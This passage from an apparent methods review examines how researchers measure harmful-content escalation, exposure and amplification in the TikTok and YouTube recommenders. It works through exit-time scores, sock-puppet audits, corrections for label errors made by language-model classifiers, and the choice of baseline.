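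Prevalence and entrapment are therefore different measures, and one can change without the other. If the system ignored the current video and picked from the three levels with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, severe videos would still make up 10% of views, but getting back would take only 1.7 steps on average. If every probability of changing level in the table were halved, the share would still be 10%, but getting back would take 20 steps.

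Counting upward moves is not enough to establish escalation. In the example, every 100 steps include on average nine moves to a more severe level and nine to a milder one.

Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, applied this exit-time calculation to maps of up to 105,143 videos. They labelled each video harmful or neutral, and defined the "segregation" of a harmful video as the expected number of steps before a random walk from it reaches any neutral one. If Q is the table of probabilities of moving from one harmful video to another, the scores are:

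z = (I − Q)⁻¹ **1**

I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The inverse gives the expected number of visits to each harmful video, and multiplying by **1** adds them up. In the three-level example, where borderline and severe both count as harmful, the ten steps from a severe video are five visits to severe videos, including the starting one, and five to borderline videos.

Fabbri and colleagues scored each map by its worst video, and the YouTube maps scored between 328 and 719 steps. These scores don't measure what happens to YouTube users, because more than 40% of the videos on the maps counted as harmful and the researchers had reconstructed the recommendation lists from simulated viewing. The worst video may also be far from typical.

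Their remedy was to replace a harmful suggestion with a neutral one, as long as the list kept at least 90% of its estimated relevance. On maps with five suggestions per video, the smaller of which had 157,620 links, ten replacements cut the worst score by over 40%. On maps with ten suggestions per video, 50 replacements cut it by nearly 80%. So few changes probably have such a large effect because the worst scores come from small clusters of videos that mostly recommend one another.

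Reaching one neutral video is a weak test of escape. In the three-level example, someone who returns to mainstream videos watches an average of ten before the next borderline one. The maps are also fixed, as Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a real recommender adjusts to what each person has watched.

A random walk also doesn't model a user who is trying to leave. The Bubble Escape Potential of Feng and colleagues compares simulated users who try to leave with users who don't, but the result depends on how hard they try. When the researchers made the explorers less adventurous and the passive users less passive, the score for the recommender TiCoSeRec fell from 1.24 to 1.05, and the explorers saw only about 5% more categories than the passive users. An exit time or escape score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the users did to get out.

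### Endpoints and pathways

Researchers studying extremism also have to choose which stage of a supposed path to it to measure. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021), written for the Global Partnership on AI, distinguishes endpoint metrics from pathway metrics. Endpoint metrics count behaviour involving terrorist or violent extremist content, such as searching for it, posting it or watching it before the platform takes it down. Pathway metrics track behaviour that may lead users to that content.

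Endpoint metrics measure the outcomes people worry about, but the outcomes they count are usually rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 searches for terrorist content, and a platform tests two recommenders on 100,000 people each. If one recommender raised that rate by 20%, we would expect 12 searchers against 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Even when a user ends up at extremist content, that may not mean they hold extremist views. Knott and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Frissen in which 36% of young adults reported having searched for Islamic State beheading videos. For most of them, curiosity seems a likelier explanation than extremism.

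Pathway metrics cover many more people. A platform could count engagement with borderline content that it demotes but does not remove, or rate everything a user engages with from 0 (unrelated to terrorism) to 1 (actual terrorist content) and track the average over time. But most people on a path may never reach the end of it. In the three-level example, a user on a borderline video has a one in three chance of reaching a severe video before returning to the mainstream, so treating all borderline viewers as on their way to severe content would be wrong for two-thirds of them.

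Knott and colleagues ask what we could conclude if users averaged 0.1 under one recommender and 0.2 under another. The higher average could mean that everyone watches slightly edgier videos, or that a few people watch terrorist content and the rest do not.

Knott and colleagues propose that platforms check pathway metrics against their own logs, using a survival model of the kind that medical researchers use to compare treatments. The model would estimate the probability, at each point in time, that a person has not yet reached a set level of engagement with terrorist content. The platform would then test whether people with higher pathway scores reach that level sooner, which would show how much a difference between 0.1 and 0.2 matters. Only platforms have the necessary logs. The same model could also be used to monitor individuals, a risk they raise in their proposal.

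### Putting content in order of severity

Measuring saturation requires only topic labels, but measuring escalation requires ranking videos from better to worse. A feed that moves from videos about vaccines to videos about elections has changed topic, but it has escalated only if the election videos are ranked as worse.

Even when people agree on the order of severity levels, the numbers assigned to those levels can determine whether average severity rises or falls. Suppose a user sees ten borderline videos in one week, then six mainstream and four severe ones in the next. If mainstream, borderline and severe videos count as 0, 1 and 2, average severity falls from 1 to 0.8. If severe videos count as 3 instead, the average rises from 1 to 1.2, which would suggest escalation.

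People may also disagree about the order because they have different harms in mind. For example, a single scale has to rank a graphic news report about a bombing above or below a calm recruitment speech by the group responsible. The report is more distressing, but the speech may be more dangerous.

Experts' lists of alternative and extremist channels overlap little, which suggests that judgements about which channels are extreme are uncertain. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in late 2020. They classified channels by combining lists from researchers, journalists and monitoring groups. Of their 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, 245 (76%) appeared on only one of the three source lists. Nearly 64% of their 290 extremist channels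 also appeared on only one list. The compilers may have looked at different channels, in which case these figures overstate their disagreement.

The classification of a single channel can greatly affect a study's results. Moving Joe Rogan's channel to another category would remove 21.8% of the time that participants spent on alternative channels. Ribeiro and co-authors place his channel in the intellectual dark web, which Fabbri and colleagues counted as harmful, so a move from Rogan to an alt-right channel would not count as escalation on their maps.

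The boundary between levels also affects exit times. If raters decided that borderline videos in the three-level example were acceptable, a user on a severe video would need 3.3 steps to get out instead of ten, even though the recommender and the user's behaviour would be the same.

Knott and colleagues note that continuous scales allow disagreements to be settled by averaging. They also argue that communities in each country should help define harmful content, and that those who suffer most from it should have the most say. But averaging can hide the disagreement that such consultation is meant to bring out. If half the raters give a video 0 and half give it 1, its average is 0.5, the same as for a video that everyone considers borderline. Publishing the spread of the ratings alongside the average would show the difference.

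## Auditing with simulated accounts

The TikTok experiment by Pecher and colleagues and the YouTube experiment by Le Merrer and colleagues used simulated accounts, also called sock puppets. A program or a researcher runs each account, following preset behaviour, and records what the platform shows. Researchers know almost everything the platform could have learned from a simulated account's behaviour, whereas a real person's feed reflects years of viewing and searching that outsiders cannot see.

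Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, call such audits simple in concept and hard in practice. Most follow the same steps:

1. Create accounts, usually new ones, and set their age, language and location. Researchers often route the traffic through the country they want to study.
2. Give each account starting signals, such as a search or a set of videos to watch.
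3. Fix a rule for what the account does from then on, for example to like every cooking video and skip the rest.
4. Record every item in the feed, in order.
5. Label the items by topic or by harm. Many audits now leave this to a language model, because one study can collect tens of thousands of videos.
6. Compare accounts that differ in only one respect, such as their first search.

The last step requires a measure of ordinary variation, because two accounts that behave identically still see different videos. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two such accounts side by side and found that the average similarity of the hashtags in their feeds was only 10%. Matching accounts elsewhere in the study scored between 25% and 38%. To account for this variation, Chandio and colleagues run several identical accounts in each condition at the same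 time, and count only the amount by which the difference between conditions exceeds the difference among identical accounts.

It also helps to check that the platform has responded to the starting signals. In the 2026 study *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, accounts first watched partisan channels. The study checked whether TikTok was recommending partisan videos to these accounts before comparing the comments they saw. Without that check, identical comments could simply mean that TikTok had not inferred the accounts' politics.

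### How quickly a feed adapts

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how long TikTok takes to respond to a user's interest. Between June and August 2024 they ran 42 bots in the United States, most of which watched about 3,000 videos over a week. Some bots simulated an interest in gaming, some in food and some in both. They used a language model to check whether each video's description and hashtags matched the bot's interest. If they did, the bot liked the video, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise the bot moved on after watching 5–10% of the video.

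The researchers then used a statistical test to find when matching videos suddenly became more common. On average, this happened after 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both. Most bots reached this point within 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of viewing. Over the whole run, 67% of the gaming bots' videos were about gaming and 52% of the food bots' videos were about food. These are large increases. By comparison, food made up only 2–4% of the feed for several of the gaming bots.

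The next video was about gaming 68% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after any other video. The current video therefore made almost no difference, unlike in the three-level example, where a severe video made another severe one much more likely. TikTok seems to have set the proportion of gaming videos based on the bot's whole history and mixed them in at a steady rate.

No real user likes and rewatches every video on a topic and follows its creator, so the speeds are probably closer to a maximum than to a typical case. Baumann and colleagues wanted to use bots with no interests as a baseline, but TikTok removed those bots during the experiment. The researchers instead compared each remaining bot's feed with its own early feed and with the feeds of bots that had the other interest.

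### Searching for help on TikTok

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) tested whether TikTok distinguishes people who ask for help from people who express distress. The study ran 30 new accounts from 1 to 7 January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for "I feel depressed and lonely" and "why do I feel so lonely and empty?" The other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Each account watched seven videos per search, for 10 to 15 seconds each.

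Every account then scrolled through 40 videos a day in its For You feed. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged from a screenshot whether each video concerned mental health, which took about seven seconds. What happened next depended on the account's rule:

- Engaged accounts watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest.
- Avoidant accounts skipped mental health videos and watched the others for another 25 seconds.
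- Passive accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds.

Combining the two kinds of search with the three rules gave six conditions, with five accounts in each. None of the accounts liked a video or followed anyone. They collected 8,727 videos in all, which seems to include about 400 from the searches.

An account's behaviour after the search affected its share of mental health videos far more than the kind of search did. These videos made up about 45% of those shown to engaged accounts after either kind of search, compared with 16–20% for passive accounts and 11–13% for avoidant ones. All the accounts started at similar levels. The share fell sharply on the second day for passive and avoidant accounts, but never reached zero.

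Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on recommendations. This is plausible, but every account in the experiment had searched for something related to mental health, so we cannot tell whether the remaining 11–13% came from the search or whether any new user would have seen as much. The rates also include the 14 videos from the searches, which would add about 3.7 percentage points to an account's weekly average if they all counted as mental health videos. Even the avoidant accounts watched each mental health video for about seven seconds, which TikTok may have treated as mild interest.

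Potentially harmful videos appeared in all six conditions. This broad category included content about suicide and self-harm, but toxic positivity ("good vibes only") and self-diagnosis made up the largest shares.

It is less clear whether searching for help reduced the harm. In one set of figures, potentially harmful videos made up 27% of what engaged accounts saw after a distress search and 18% after a help search. In a second set, restricted to the For You feed, the shares were 42% and 43%. All the videos came from that feed from the second day on, so the two sets should be nearly the same. At least one must be wrong. If the second is right, searching for help did not protect engaged accounts.

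### Three countries and four ages

Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran a larger audit in France, Italy and Sweden. They used three accounts for each combination of country and age (13, 16, 19 or 40). In December 2025 and January 2026 the accounts only scrolled. In April 2026 they scrolled, searched for 21 terms related to harm, such as the local words for "blood", "casino" and "lose weight", and then scrolled again. The audit collected 36,971 different videos across the two rounds.

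A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled a sample of the videos as harmful or not, based on each video's caption, a transcript and eight still frames. It used 13 categories based on TikTok's rules and produced 5,227 usable labels. All the labelling, including a second version that used full videos, cost about $50.

Between 35% and 56% of the videos returned by the searches were harmful. In ten of the 12 combinations, that share was 1.5 to 7.5 times the share in the feed just before the searches. Saffari and Pierri point out that searching for harmful content should return more of it, but they find the size of the increase and the lack of any visible warning notable. The accounts simulating 13-year-olds got nearly as much harmful content from their searches as the adult accounts.

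After the searches, the feeds went back to within a few percentage points of where they had been. This seems to conflict with the lasting footprint that Jamie and colleagues describe, but the accounts behaved differently. Saffari and Pierri's accounts paused for only half a second to a second between scrolls, so TikTok had little sign that they were interested in anything.

Italy had the highest rates of the three countries at every age in the winter round, but its April rates were very different:

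| Age of Italian accounts | Winter scrolling | April, before searching | April, search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 27.9% | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| 16 | 43.0% | 34.4% | 45.7% |
| 19 | 48.6% | 6.9% | 50.4% |
| 40 | 37.2% | 7.5% | 49.2% |

The rate for Italy's 19-year-old accounts fell from 48.6%, the highest in the winter round, to 6.9% about three months later. In April, Italy no longer had the highest rate for accounts aged 19 or 40. Each figure is based on about 100 to 150 labelled videos, so chance in the choice of videos is unlikely to explain such a drop. TikTok may have changed something, or one or two of the three accounts may have had an unusual feed. Either way, a single round would have given a misleading picture of Italy.

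Most of the 48.6% was content that TikTok allows for adults, such as sexually suggestive videos. Content that it bans for everyone made up 2.7 percentage points. Among the 13-year-old accounts, Sweden had the most banned content in the winter round, at 15.1%, compared with 10.7% in Italy.

Saffari and Pierri investigated the source of Italy's winter lead. Videos that also appeared in France or Sweden were no more likely to be harmful in Italian feeds than elsewhere. Of the videos that appeared only in Italy, 41.7% were harmful. This suggests the difference comes from the local pool of videos, but outsiders can't tell whether Italian creators post more harmful material or TikTok moderates it less.

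### What label errors do to the results

All of these percentages depend on a language model's labels. To check them, two native speakers per country labelled 300 videos and settled their disagreements by discussion. Saffari and Pierri report a Cohen's κ (kappa) of 0.42 between the model and the final human labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

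The model agreed with the annotators on 75% of videos. Chance would have produced 57% agreement, so κ is 0.18 ÷ 0.43, or 0.42. The annotators reached a κ of only 0.54 with each other before they discussed their disagreements, so part of the problem is that people don't agree on what is harmful.

Kappa does not show which way the errors go. For that we need sensitivity, the share of harmful videos that the model flags, and specificity, the share of harmless videos that it leaves alone. The flagged share combines correct flags and false ones:

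flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20% of the videos in one feed and 12% in another, the true shares of harmful videos are 16.7% (0.10 ÷ 0.60) and 3.3% (0.02 ÷ 0.60). Out of 1,000 videos in the second feed, 33 are harmful, and the classifier flags 23 of them. It also flags 97 of the 967 harmless videos, so about four in five flags are false.

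Jamie and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are imperfect, but argue that this should have relatively little effect on differences between conditions if the error rates are similar. In the example, the error rates are identical, but the gap between the feeds is 8 points before correction and 13.3 after it. The first feed appears to have 1.7 times as much harmful content as the second, but actually has five times as much. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that equal error rates generally shrink a difference by a factor of sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here. Equal error rates preserve the order of the two conditions, but not the size of the gap or the ratio.

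If the classifier's error rates differ between feeds, it can even rank the feeds in the wrong order. Suppose 10% of the videos in each feed are harmful and sensitivity is 0.7 for both, but specificity is 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. The classifier will flag 11.5% of the first feed and 20.5% of the second, a gap of nine percentage points.

The correction can be applied to the mental health audit. In a check of 100 videos against one person's labels, the classifier found every mental health video, but only 63% of its flags were correct. It flagged 25.2% of all videos in the audit. If 37% of those flags were wrong, false flags made up 9.3% of all videos. About 84% of videos were not about mental health, so the false-positive rate was about 11%. This is close to the total share of videos flagged for the avoidant accounts.

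That estimate is rough, because the check was small. A precision of 63% would fit 12 correct flags out of 19, for example, which would make the false-positive rate 8%. The table shows both versions:

| Condition | Flagged | Corrected, 11% false positives | Corrected, 8% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged, distress search | 45.3% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Engaged, help search | 45.4% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
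| Passive, distress search | 20.2% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Passive, help search | 16.3% | 5.9% | 9.1% |
| Avoidant, distress search | 12.6% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Avoidant, help search | 10.9% | −0.2% | 3.2% |

The main finding, that engaged accounts saw far more mental health content than the others, clearly holds after correction, and the gap is slightly wider. The evidence that avoidance never gets rid of this content is much weaker. The corrected share of mental health content for avoidant accounts is between zero and 5%, and the videos from the first day's searches could account for most of that.

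One number in the table is negative, which is impossible for a real share. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains, this happens whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false-positive rate. Here the shortfall is tiny and could easily be chance. The avoidant accounts may also have had a lower false-positive rate than the others, since their feeds contained more dance videos, which are hard to mistake for videos about depression. In that case, more of their flagged videos would actually be about depression.

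False positives also add up over a session. Jamie and colleagues found that at least 98.5% of sessions included a potentially harmful video within the first 40. They don't give a false-positive rate for this label, but if it were 8%, a feed with no harmful videos would still have at least one video flagged in 96% of sessions.

### When the correction fails

The errors are larger in the European audit. Overall, the model correctly flagged 52 of 100 harmful videos in the human-labelled sample (sensitivity 0.52) and wrongly flagged 24 of 190 harmless ones (specificity 0.87). If these error rates were the same in two groups, the measured difference between the groups would be about 0.39 of its true size.

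The results change greatly when each country gets its own correction, with error rates worked out from the precision and recall that Saffari and Pierri report:

| Country | Flagged by the model | Corrected | Harmful in the human-labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 27.0% | 75% | 19% |
| Italy | 35.5% | 47% | 48% |
| Sweden | 28.0% | 32% | 35% |

For Italy and Sweden, the corrected figures are close to what the annotators found, but the French figure of 75% is not credible. The human-labelled sample contained only 18 harmful French videos, and the model detected six of them. This makes the divisor in the formula about 0.25, which quadruples any error in the numerator. If the model had detected nine of the 18, the corrected share would have been 45%. The model also flagged about twice as large a share of French videos in the main audit as in the human-labelled sample, so the two sets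 of videos may not be comparable.

In this case the human labels are better evidence than the corrected ones, and they support Italy's lead. But each country had its own annotators, and the Italian pair may have been stricter than the French pair.

The correction also fails for the searches, because in six of the 12 combinations the model flagged a smaller share of the feed before the search than its overall false-positive rate of 12.6%. Chance may explain some of these cases. But the model probably made fewer mistakes on ordinary feeds than on search results, which would include many harmless videos about weight loss or gambling. If so, part of the increase of 1.5 to 7.5 times could come from more false flags.

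*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) raises the same problem for content that platforms measure at scale. If the model makes more mistakes on risky or popular videos, error rates from a convenient test set will be wrong for the feed. The remedy is to draw the test videos the same way as the sample. The paper also shows that small error rates can badly distort estimates for rare categories. If one video in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of all flags are false. Estimates of the amount of suicide content in a feed are especially vulnerable to this.

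The uncertainty in the final result should include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, randomly redrew both the data and the error rates 10,000 times and corrected the result each time, so the spread of the corrected results reflects the uncertainty in both.

No formula can determine whose label is right when annotators disagree. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applied the correction to Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, 23.3% of which the model had classed as educational. The corrected share was 19.5% using the agreed human labels, 12.7% using only the first annotator's labels, and 24% using only the second's. "Harmful" is at least as open to interpretation as "educational", so the results of a harm audit could vary just as much depending on the annotator.

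### Trying to repeat earlier audits

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two well-known TikTok audits, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and co-authors (2024). Both had studied how location, watch time, likes and follows affect the For You feed. The attempt took about nine person-months. The team had to write its own code and adjust the method, so its study was closer to a new audit than to a repetition.

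Some of the obstacles came from the original studies. The published code for one was missing essential parts, and the link to the code for the other didn't work. The papers left out details such as how long a bot should watch a video in some conditions. The original researchers also hadn't released the videos their bots saw, so nobody could check whether a different result came from a new algorithm or from new videos. Mosnar and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier design, in which bots sometimes watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos.

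TikTok had also changed since the 2022 audit. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream, and the structure of the web page changed several times during the new audit. One set of bots in the 2022 audit had followed a sports event that was long over by the time of the new one. TikTok banned five bots towards the end of the new audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned bots so quickly that the audit could not run.

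Several findings came out differently:

| Question | Earlier audits | Mosnar and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which action changes the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching for longer |
| Does watching more than 75% of a video add much? | No | Yes, when the bot watches it four times over |
| What share of the feed matches the bot's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

Following may have had little effect in 2025 because TikTok did not register most of the bots' follows, rather than because it had started to give more weight to watch time. The team used European data protection law to request the data that TikTok held on its bots. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, whereas likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

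This matters for other audits that use the website, such as that of Baumann and colleagues, whose bots liked videos, followed accounts and rewatched videos in a web browser. If TikTok also ignored likes and follows in 2024, the rewatching alone would have produced the rapid change in their feeds. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) instead audits the mobile app, which is harder to automate but closer to how most people use TikTok.

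### Choices that change the answer

The attempted reproduction also showed that location can look decisive or fairly modest, depending on how similarity between feeds is measured. Mosnar and colleagues compared the feeds of accounts in different countries in two ways. When they measured the share of hashtags two videos had in common, accounts in the United States were roughly ten times as similar to each other as to most accounts elsewhere. When they counted two videos as similar if they shared a single hashtag, the scores were 80–90% within the United States and about 65% across countries.

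Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about YouTube's recommender. A 2022 audit by Haroon and co-authors found that it pushed users towards more biased and radical political videos, while other studies found that it steered them to the mainstream. Chandio and colleagues suspected that the studies' methods partly explained the disagreement, so they tested those methods. They trained each bot on 32 videos, started it from a chosen "seed" video and followed the recommendations for ten steps.

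The seed, the video a bot started from, affected the popularity of recommended videos more than the bot's training did. When bots with the same training started from a popular video instead of an obscure one, the recommended videos had between 1.5 and 2.9 million more views on average, after allowing for ordinary variation. Changing all 32 training videos made a difference of 0.8 to 1.8 million views. An audit that builds a viewing history and then picks one unusual seed may therefore mostly measure the effect of the seed.

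Recommendations also changed with depth. At the first step, they averaged 13.7 million views and came from a wide range of channels. By the tenth step, the average was 6 million and the range of channels was narrower. Two researchers who report their data correctly could therefore describe the same system differently, as mainstream if they stop early or as a rabbit hole if they keep going.

Other choices made no detectable difference, including whether the bot logged in and whether it watched half or all of each video. Chandio and colleagues recommend such shortcuts to save money. The evidence for some of them is weak, though, because each comparison used only a few runs. The result for watching 50% of a video instead of 25% is compatible with anything from a drop of 3.5 million views to a gain of 1.5 million. The advice about watch time clearly doesn't apply to TikTok, where watching for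 longer was the strongest signal Mosnar and colleagues found.

The method used to label videos can affect an audit's results as much as the bots' behaviour does. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) also used accounts in Italy, and Pierri worked on both studies. It found that fewer than 10% of the videos in the For You feed were harmful, whereas the later audit found 28–49% in its winter round. Xue and colleagues had used a language model to label each video from its description alone. When Saffari and Pierri tested a smaller model from the same family, it identified 13% of harmful videos from the caption and transcript, and 47% when still frames were added. Much of the apparent rise in harmful content could therefore come from giving the model visual content as well as text.

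Even a perfectly labelled audit describes artificial users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, lists the usual compromises: new accounts, one interest per account and a few days of data from a single country. Teenagers have several interests and accounts that are years old. Some researchers reduce the problem by starting bots from real people's viewing histories, while others run far more tests. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 audit experiments, whereas the mental health audit used five accounts per condition. More tests reduce the influence of any one unusual account, but they do not make the accounts behave more like people.

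## Amplification: separating the algorithm's part from the user's

Studies usually express amplification as a ratio to the chosen baseline:

amplification ratio = share of the feed ÷ share under the baseline

Suppose harmful videos make up 4% of a user's ranked feed and would make up 2% of a chronological one. The ratio of the two shares is 2.0, so the ranking seems to have doubled the user's exposure. If the baseline is instead a list of the platform's most popular videos, 5% of which are harmful, the ratio is 0.8. Many studies subtract 1 from the ratio and report a percentage, which here gives +100% and −20%.

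The choice of baseline can also change the result with real data. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) attached content warnings, such as "blood/gore", to 32,604 films and 306,111 works of fan fiction. For 1,000 users from each dataset, they compared how common each warning was in 100 recommendations and in the items the user had liked. For films, a popularity ranking, which listed the best-rated titles, amplified warnings more than a random selection did, but for fan fiction it amplified them less. Against a random baseline, the ranking would therefore look harmful for films and protective for fan fiction.

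Personalised recommenders amplified warnings least in both datasets. The film result needs some caution because volunteers vote on which warnings apply, and nobody had voted on 79% of the film-warning pairs. If pairs without votes counted as having no warning, a recommender could appear to amplify warnings less just by choosing obscure films.

### Bots and real viewers on YouTube

A long argument about YouTube depended partly on this choice. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) trained 100,000 simulated accounts by having each watch 100 videos of one political leaning, for 30 seconds per video. The accounts then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for up to 20 steps. Each video got a slant score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on the public figures followed by people who tweeted it.

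By the twentieth step, the share of right-wing videos shown to right-wing accounts had grown to 1.37 times its starting level, and the share of left-wing videos shown to left-wing accounts had grown to 1.32 times. The videos that accounts watched from their own side also became slightly more slanted, with the average score moving from 0.78 to 0.83 for right-wing accounts and from −0.80 to −0.86 for left-wing accounts. These scores measure how one-sided a video's Twitter audience was, which is not quite the same as how extreme the video was.

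The baseline was the set of starting videos, which the researchers had divided equally among five leanings, so a ratio of 1.37 means that a leaning's share rose from 20% to about 27%. The ratio does not compare YouTube with what people would have watched without its recommender.

Records of real viewing suggested the opposite. In 2021 Homa Hosseinmardi and co-authors analysed the browsing histories of more than 300,000 people. According to Haroon and colleagues' summary, 31.8% of views of extreme videos came from video recommendations and 8.5% from the homepage. The total, about 40%, is substantial, but Haroon and colleagues also cite an estimate that recommendations produce almost 70% of all viewing on YouTube. If both figures are right, extreme videos depended on recommendations less than ordinary videos did.

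Studies that use viewing records can see what people clicked but not what YouTube offered them. Bots record the recommendations, but only those shown to somebody who clicks on whatever comes next, and few people watch YouTube like that.

### The amplification paradox

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a small simulation to show how both results could be true. It has 600 users, ordered from left to right, and 600 videos on five topics from far left to far right. Each user gets a fixed amount of value (utility) from each topic. For each user, the recommender finds the ten users with the most similar histories and suggests 20 videos based on what those ten watched.

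After a warm-up period, the researchers reset one user's history to a single video and let that user choose again in one of two ways. Users who picked at random, as audit bots do, saw more and more far-left and far-right videos, whichever video they started with. For those who started with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. Far-right videos make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so the recommender amplified them relative to that baseline.

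Other users pick in proportion to utility. For them the researchers used a different baseline, the share of each topic a user would watch if choosing freely from the whole catalogue:

baseline for a topic = user's total utility from that topic ÷ user's total utility from all videos

On average, these users watched less far-left and far-right content than this baseline, so by this measure the recommender reduced how much of it they watched. Both cases involved the same recommender, but they differed in how the users chose and what the researchers compared them with.

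The chance that a user picks an extreme video depends heavily on its utility to her. Suppose three of the 20 suggestions are extreme. Someone who clicks at random picks one of them 15% of the time. If a user values an extreme video a tenth as much as the others, the chance is 0.3 ÷ 17.3, or 1.7%. If she values it twice as much, the chance is 6 ÷ 23, or 26%. The reconciliation therefore works only if most people get little out of extreme videos.

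The model uses a very strong form of this assumption. Its parameters imply that a user in the exact middle values a centrist video roughly 3,000 times as much as a far-right one, so she is practically certain to ignore the far-right one. They also imply that about one user in six values far-left or far-right videos most of all. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran only this one set of parameters, and they compare the model to an existence proof, meaning it shows the explanation is possible.

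Some evidence supports a weaker version of the assumption. In a report for the Anti-Defamation League, Chen and co-authors found that 9.2% of 915 YouTube users had watched a video from an extreme channel, and that less than 1% of the recommendations people followed led to such a video. But people who were seldom offered these videos had little chance to choose them. Extreme videos may also attract people who don't agree with them, such as the young adults who searched for beheading videos. And the model's result applies to any niche content, including Japanese carpentry, so it may not hold for a conspiracy video with mass appeal.

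A better test would compare how people react when the system happens to offer them something more or less extreme. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes how a platform could do this without a new experiment. Many recommenders have some randomness, so the platform can log the item it showed, an item it could have shown instead, and the relative probability of each. The paper proves that such logs can identify the average effect of showing more of some feature, even when unobserved preferences influence which pairs come up. However, if a platform's extreme videos also tend to be shorter, the estimate will include the effect of their length.

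### Counterfactual bots

The simulation invents its users' preferences. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used real ones instead. They started from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, which the market research company Nielsen had collected between October 2021 and December 2022. The method works like this:

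1. The researchers take 120 consecutive YouTube videos from one person's history.
2. Four logged-in bots watch the first 60, each for about half as long as the person did. To YouTube, all four now appear to have the same tastes.
3. The first bot, the control, continues with the person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three switch to a fixed rule for 60 videos. One always takes the top "up next" suggestion, one picks at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
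5. The researchers score each video's partisanship by its channel and compare the bots.

They interpret the gap as the user's contribution:

user's contribution = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

If the person then watched videos averaging 0.20 and the bot's averaged 0.05, the person's own preferences would account for the gap of 0.15. A negative gap would mean the recommender served more partisan videos than the person chose.

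The main experiment copied 125 histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing. The researchers deliberately overrepresented the heavy far-right histories because they made up only about 1% of the full sample. With repeats, the bots completed 1,304 runs.

For centrist viewers, the gap was small. For far-right viewers, all three rules led to less partisan videos than the person had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so thirty more would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation of the partisanship scores. The results were similar for far-left viewers, and for bots that also subscribed to the person's favourite channels. Partisanship did not rise noticeably as the bots followed more recommendations. It did rise in the 2022 audit, where the accounts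 had watched only videos of one leaning.

A second experiment measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos after a user stops watching them. Bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 or 120 videos and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar 30 to 40 videos after the switch, regardless of the length of the far-right history. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90 videos, and the decline there was slower for bots with the longer history.

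This is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not, on average, push passive viewers towards partisan extremes. It is weaker evidence about how much of a person's viewing comes from her own preferences. The control bot replays what a real person watched, and she had probably found some of those videos through recommendations. Earlier recommendations may also have changed her tastes. The formula counts both effects as part of her own preferences.

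Averaging over random choices can also hide a partisan video on the list. Suppose a homepage offers 14 neutral videos and one partisan video with a score of 0.5. A bot that picks at random averages 0.03, while a person who always picks the partisan video averages 0.5. The formula would attribute the difference of 0.47 to the person, although the recommender offered her the video every time. Someone worried about vulnerable users would care more about that one video than about the average.

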